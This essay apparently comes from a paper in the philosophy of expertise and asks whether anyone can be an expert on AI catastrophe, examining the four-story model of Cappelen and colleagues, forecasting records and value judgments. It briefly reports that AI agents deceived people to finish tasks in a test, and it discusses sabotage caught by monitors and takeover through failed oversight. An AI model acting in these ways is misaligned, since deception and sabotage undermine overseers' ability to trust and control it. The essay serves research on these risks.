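Even the technical plateau is not purely a matter for computer scientists. If they proved that no machine could be much more intelligent than a person, millions of AI systems as capable as people might still control much of the economy and many weapons. Cappelen and colleagues think a conflict with these systems could destroy us, and whether it would is a question about economics and war.

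The argument against oversight depends least on knowledge of AI. Most safeguards rely on something fallible, such as a person noticing a warning or a switch working, and small risks add up over time. If safeguards had a 0.1 percent chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one disaster over a thousand years would be 63 percent. A reliability engineer could check that reasoning without having trained a model. She would also notice that the result depends heavily on the period, since the same yearly risk gives only 7 percent over 75 years.

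### From four stories to one probability

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. If *t*, *c*, *a* and *o* are the probabilities that technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight succeed, the probability of destruction is

(1 − *t*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *o*).

The stories may depend on one another, so each probability has to be conditional on the earlier stories in the list having failed. Cappelen and colleagues calculate the result for several imaginary people.

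| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The paper also considers someone who gives each story a probability between 5 and 25 percent. That person should put the probability of destruction between 32 and 81 percent, although the paper gives the lower figure as 24.

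Multiplying the probabilities turns moderate disagreements about each story into an enormous disagreement about the overall risk. The strong optimist thinks each story nine times as likely as the pessimist does, and so gets a probability of destruction 6,561 times lower. Cappelen and colleagues find the strong optimist overconfident and argue that the risk is at least 5 percent. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of at most 80 percent must give extremely powerful AI at least a 20 percent chance of arriving. To keep the overall risk below 5 percent, they must also be more than 75 percent confident that alignment or oversight will work.

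The arithmetic is right, but the result depends partly on how many stories people list. Cappelen and colleagues mention some unusual ones, such as several hostile AI systems that keep one another in check, and treat them as special cases of the main four. If the moderate optimist counted that example as a fifth story with a 50 percent chance, the calculated risk would fall from 6.25 to about 3.1 percent. The calculation is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for estimating the risk.

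Expertise on one part of the question can also contribute little to the overall estimate. Suppose a researcher knows that alignment has exactly a 50 percent chance of success, but can only place the chance of each of the other three stories between 10 and 90 percent. Her probability of destruction could be anywhere from 0.05 to 36 percent.

### The case that nobody can be an expert on it

AI has never caused a catastrophe of this kind, so nobody has a record of predicting one. If it did cause human extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that this leaves no good way to justify a probability. They think a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic in only three ways:

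- **Induction** uses similar events in the past. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For extinction from AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these tells us whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.
- **Deduction** uses a theory that both sides trust. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments develop.
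- **Subjective judgment** asks the sceptic to trust the forecaster's record. But if someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we would not start preparing for them.

The problem with induction is again the choice of reference class, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this problem is a matter of degree. No reference class is uniquely correct, even for car accidents. But an insurer who chooses a different set of accidents might change an estimate by 20 percent, while estimates of the risk from AI vary by orders of magnitude.

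They add that ordinary scoring can hardly detect people who exaggerate small risks. Suppose two forecasters answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. One always gives the true probability, and the other does too, except that she never goes below 1 percent. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster scored better.

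That figure is so high because the two forecasters answer different questions, and 99 percent of the questions don't test the flaw. If both answered the same questions, all about events with probabilities below 1 percent, roughly a thousand would be enough. So researchers could find out who estimates small probabilities well, but they would still have to show that the skill carries over to AI.

Even forecasts of less extreme events lack a track record. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that no forecasts of AGI have resolved, so we can't use them to check anyone's calibration. They also note that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about the risk. If knowing the data were enough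 to answer the question, we would expect them to agree more.

The parts of the question also differ greatly. Someone who tests AI models can run the same experiment many times and see the results within hours, which are good conditions for developing a skill. Someone who wants to predict whether the world would ban a profitable technology and keep it banned has few cases to learn from. Cappelen and colleagues mention the treaty against chemical weapons and the taboo against human cloning, but neither technology was expected to do most of the world's work. A person could be excellent at running the experiments and poor at predicting the politics, and we have little evidence about how often the two skills go together.

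Researchers have also done little to combine them. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that very few drew on several disciplines and almost none discussed the chips, money and political conditions that any future AI would depend on. They conclude that these imagined futures can be neither proved nor disproved, and that we can only judge how plausible they are. Their search ended in September 2024 and left out the websites and reports where AI safety researchers publish much of their work. The review also shows only how people have studied the question so far, and a field can be fragmented just because it is new.

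Together, these points make a strong case against relying on anyone's overall probability. They do not show that all judgments about the risk are worthless, and Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgments themselves. They oppose restrictions on AI development partly because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk. They could fairly reply that we can know whether a policy raises or lowers a risk without knowing how large the risk is, but an AI safety researcher who thinks faster development makes a catastrophe more likely could say the same.

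### Does "catastrophe" include a value judgment?

Epidemiologists have only partial expertise on whether to lock down a country. Fileva points out that this is partly because someone has to decide how much each effect of a lockdown matters. Even if every epidemiologist recommended a lockdown, their agreement would not make that decision expert opinion.

She uses the example of a cancer patient, Ana, to separate knowing the effects of a decision from deciding how much they matter. Chemotherapy would make Ana's cancer 10 percent less likely to return, but it would also make her ill and keep her away from work for months. Her oncologist is an expert on those effects. Whether the treatment is worth it depends on what Ana cares about, and a retired man of seventy-five with the same disease might reasonably choose differently.

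"Should governments stop the development of AI?" is like the question of whether to lock down during a pandemic, since people must weigh the danger against the medicines and wealth that AI might bring. "Will AI cause a catastrophe?" is closer to asking how many people the virus will kill, because people can recognise that everyone has died without weighing values.

It is less clear whether loss of control counts as a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues count the loss of meaningful choices as destruction but not the loss of political power, and people could reasonably draw the line elsewhere. Suppose an AI runs every government well, and people can live, travel and worship as they like but cannot vote it out. A computer scientist has no special authority to say whether that is a catastrophe. A survey can avoid the problem by describing the outcome in detail and asking only how likely it is.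 This follows the advice in Penn State's *Expert Judgments* to separate technical judgments from value judgments as far as possible and to break complex judgments into simpler ones.

Values seem to explain only a small part of the public disagreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two sides settled everything else. On average, 40 percent of these concerned what causes what, 26 percent what will happen, 19 percent present facts and 11 percent values.

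One of their pairs is LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks people cannot keep superintelligence under control permanently. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, which would let people develop countermeasures as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks one failure could be final.

Podcast guests often leave their values unstated, so the 11 percent may be too low. But the analysis by language models attempted to infer unstated values, and it found values behind about a third of the disagreements in a separate debate about AI companions, so it could evidently detect disputes about values where they were common. Fileva's point about values is therefore a stronger objection to experts who tell governments what to do about AI than to experts who predict what AI will do. Her point about partial expertise applies to both.

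### The case that it is a domain

The different parts of the question are causally connected, unlike an arbitrary list such as the facts on page 47 of the encyclopedia, so a discovery about one part can change what a specialist in another ought to believe. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, governments see no need for a ban, and ten years later a more powerful AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity. A political scientist who wants to predict whether governments will impose a ban therefore has to know how well safety technology works.

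The same kind of connection brought together the chemists, palaeontologists and geophysicists who studied the end of the dinosaurs. They had little in common until the discovery of the iridium gave them a shared problem. In 1980 none of them had a record of explaining mass extinctions correctly, because there were no solved cases to test them on. They became reliable about what had hit the earth because several kinds of evidence pointed to the same answer. The lack of past successes is therefore a weaker objection than it first appears, at least where other evidence can take their place.

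Fileva describes a simpler case of combined expertise. To judge an English translation of Proust, a person has to know both French and English. Many people have only one of these skills, but good judges of translation still exist. AI catastrophe involves many more fields, but a person can learn what political scientists have found about arms control without mastering all of political science.

Forecasters can already get feedback on some parts of the question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021, in which skilled forecasters predicted AI's scores on the MATH and MMLU tests. They badly underestimated its progress. They did so again in a follow-up contest for 2023, and experts underestimated it even more. But in the 2022 tournament, the experts came closer than the superforecasters. These results show that people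 can test themselves and learn from their mistakes, though they don't establish which group is better at predicting AI.

A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus similarly argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that if people state their beliefs as probabilities, others can track who is consistently right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree. They think someone who has correctly predicted when AI would reach various milestones will probably do well at predicting later ones, provided the milestones are clearly defined.

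Researchers get feedback on alignment and oversight too. The British institute's test refuted the claim that current agents would not deceive people to finish a task. Other incidents can show whether monitoring systems detect such behaviour in time. This evidence comes from systems that people can still stop, so it may be a poor guide to systems they cannot. But people who study the incidents know something relevant that others don't.

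A group may also do better than any of its members. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast in its tournament was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Narayanan and Kapoor object that combining forecasts does not help if most forecasters share the same bias. This happened in the tournament, where both groups underestimated AI's progress on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the International Mathematical Olympiad. Combining forecasts from people with different training should help more, as it did when sedimentologists corrected the microfossil specialists.

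Finally, an open question can have experts, as Ballantyne's definition allows. Physicists were experts on gravitational waves for decades before anyone detected one. By this standard, some people are probably experts on AI catastrophe already. But a listener can't use the definition to decide whether to believe them when they put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent.

### Three things a person could be good at

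Much of the dispute about expertise on AI catastrophe comes from treating three abilities as one: knowing the arguments and evidence, judging particular parts of the question well, and giving an accurate probability of catastrophe.

Goldman calls someone who can only discuss the arguments and evidence an expert in the weak sense. He distinguishes a domain's primary questions, which its researchers most want to answer, from secondary questions about the existing evidence and what leading researchers make of it. An expert in the strong sense knows a great deal about both, while an expert in the weak sense may know only the answers to the secondary questions. Grundmann describes weak expertise as expertise on a field's literature.

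Two people can therefore be weak experts and give opposite answers to the primary question. There is good evidence that people can reach this level on AI catastrophe. In the adversarial collaboration of 2023, the concerned and sceptical forecasters came to understand one another's arguments, but their estimates of the risk remained far apart, so at least one group must have been far from the best estimate. A weak expert can still help a listener by explaining which objections have been answered and which have not.

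People can judge some parts of the question better than others. Specialists in computer security regularly find out whether they were right about a system's weaknesses. People who forecast AI progress also have a record, though so far it consists largely of underestimates. There is no record for a worldwide ban that lasts for centuries, or for control of systems far more capable than people.

Nobody knows whether people who forecast one part of the AI catastrophe question well tend to forecast the others well. Researchers could find out by asking the same people questions that will be settled within two years, some on each of the four parts. These might cover the longest software task an AI can complete, new legal limits on training, how often models deceive people in a standard test, and the share of attempted sabotage that monitoring systems catch. If the same people did well on all four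 parts, this would be the first evidence that skill carries across the whole question. If different people did well on each, anyone seeking advice on the whole question should consult a team.

There is no comparable evidence that anyone can give an accurate overall probability. In principle, people could do so by combining good judgments of the parts. Suppose the true chance of each of the four stories failing is 50 percent and a team puts each at 60 percent. The team's overall answer would be 13 percent instead of the correct 6.25 percent, an error of about a factor of two. That would be a great improvement on present estimates, which differ by factors of ten or a hundred. But a team would need to be nearly that accurate on every part, including those on which nobody gets feedback.

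The four accounts of a domain differ in which of these abilities they can help a listener identify.

| Account of a domain | Knows the arguments and evidence | Judges the parts well | Gives an accurate overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Yes, by testing what the person knows | Only where the answers are known | No, since nobody knows the answer yet |
| Method | Only in part, since a skilled person may not have read the literature | Yes, where people have tested the method | Only if a tested method reaches that far, which nobody has shown |
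| Community | Yes, by asking whether members find the person well informed | Partly, since members teach one another practical skills | No, since a whole community can be wrong |
| Question | Yes, once we know what evidence the question needs | Yes, if each part has its own questions and record | It names the ability exactly but cannot show that anyone has it |

The community account is best for finding weak experts. A gravitational-wave physicist could tell that Collins understood the field, and an AI safety researcher could similarly tell whether a critic had understood the argument about off switches. The method account is more useful to a listener for the parts of the catastrophe question, because it directs attention to what a person's skill has been tested on. Only the question account makes the overall probability of catastrophe a separate domain, but a domain with one question has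 Feldman's single-case problem, since one right answer could be a lucky guess.

### How the earlier cases compare

Most of the earlier cases have at least one feature that AI catastrophe lacks.

| Case | What fixes the domain | Is there feedback? | Does success carry over to other questions? | How AI catastrophe compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax law and coin tosses | An arbitrary combination | Yes, on both | No | Its parts affect one another |
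| Chess | The reach of a practised skill | Yes, after every game | Yes, but less in unfamiliar openings | Nobody has practised on earlier cases |
| Gravitational-wave physics | A community with tacit knowledge | Yes, from the detectors | Yes within the field, but not to nearby fields | It has a community, but no result has tested the community's overall estimates |
| Astrology | A community with a shared doctrine | Yes, and astrologers fail the tests | No skill to carry over | Its researchers can run experiments that others repeat |
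| The dinosaur extinction | One question about the past | Yes, as new evidence turns up | Partly, from what hit the earth to how the animals died | It mixes fields in the same way, but the event has left no traces |
| Lie detection | The field that a court chooses | Sometimes | Not safely from a single crime to screening employees | The choice of field again affects who counts as an expert |
| Forecasting elections and wars | A routine for estimating probabilities | Yes, usually within a year or so | Yes, on other short-range questions | The deadline is often decades away, and people disagree about where to start |

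The dinosaur extinction is the closest match, but it had already happened when people began to study it. AI researchers can collect more evidence about present systems, but whether AI causes a catastrophe also depends on decisions people have not yet made. A good estimate today could become a bad one next year because a government changed its policy.

Under the question account, "Will AI cause a catastrophe?" therefore marks out a field of study. Its parts belong together, it has its own literature, and some people know that literature far better than others. The ability to judge some of its parts also meets the stricter standard, which requires that others be able to rely on an expert's answers. Nobody has shown that the ability to judge the overall probability of catastrophe meets that standard. We can't say that it fails the test of projectibility either, because there are no results to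 test it against.

People may have to act before that changes. Fileva allows that partial expertise is sometimes the best available. In her example, a giant asteroid is about to hit the earth, and it would be reasonable to spend trillions of dollars diverting it without waiting for economists to compare the costs. The example works because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, so there are reliable experts on the part of the question that matters most. With AI, people disagree about whether we are heading for a catastrophe at all.

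Sarma and colleagues instead compare preparing for AI catastrophe to military planning for a war over Taiwan. Planners prepare for such a war without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and would have grave consequences. If they treated AI the same way, they would need experts who could say which dangers were plausible, what early signs to look for and which precautions might work. Answering those questions takes knowledge of the evidence and good judgment about parts of the problem. Planners would still need at least a rough overall probability to decide how much to spend, since money spent preparing for AI can't be spent preparing for other things.
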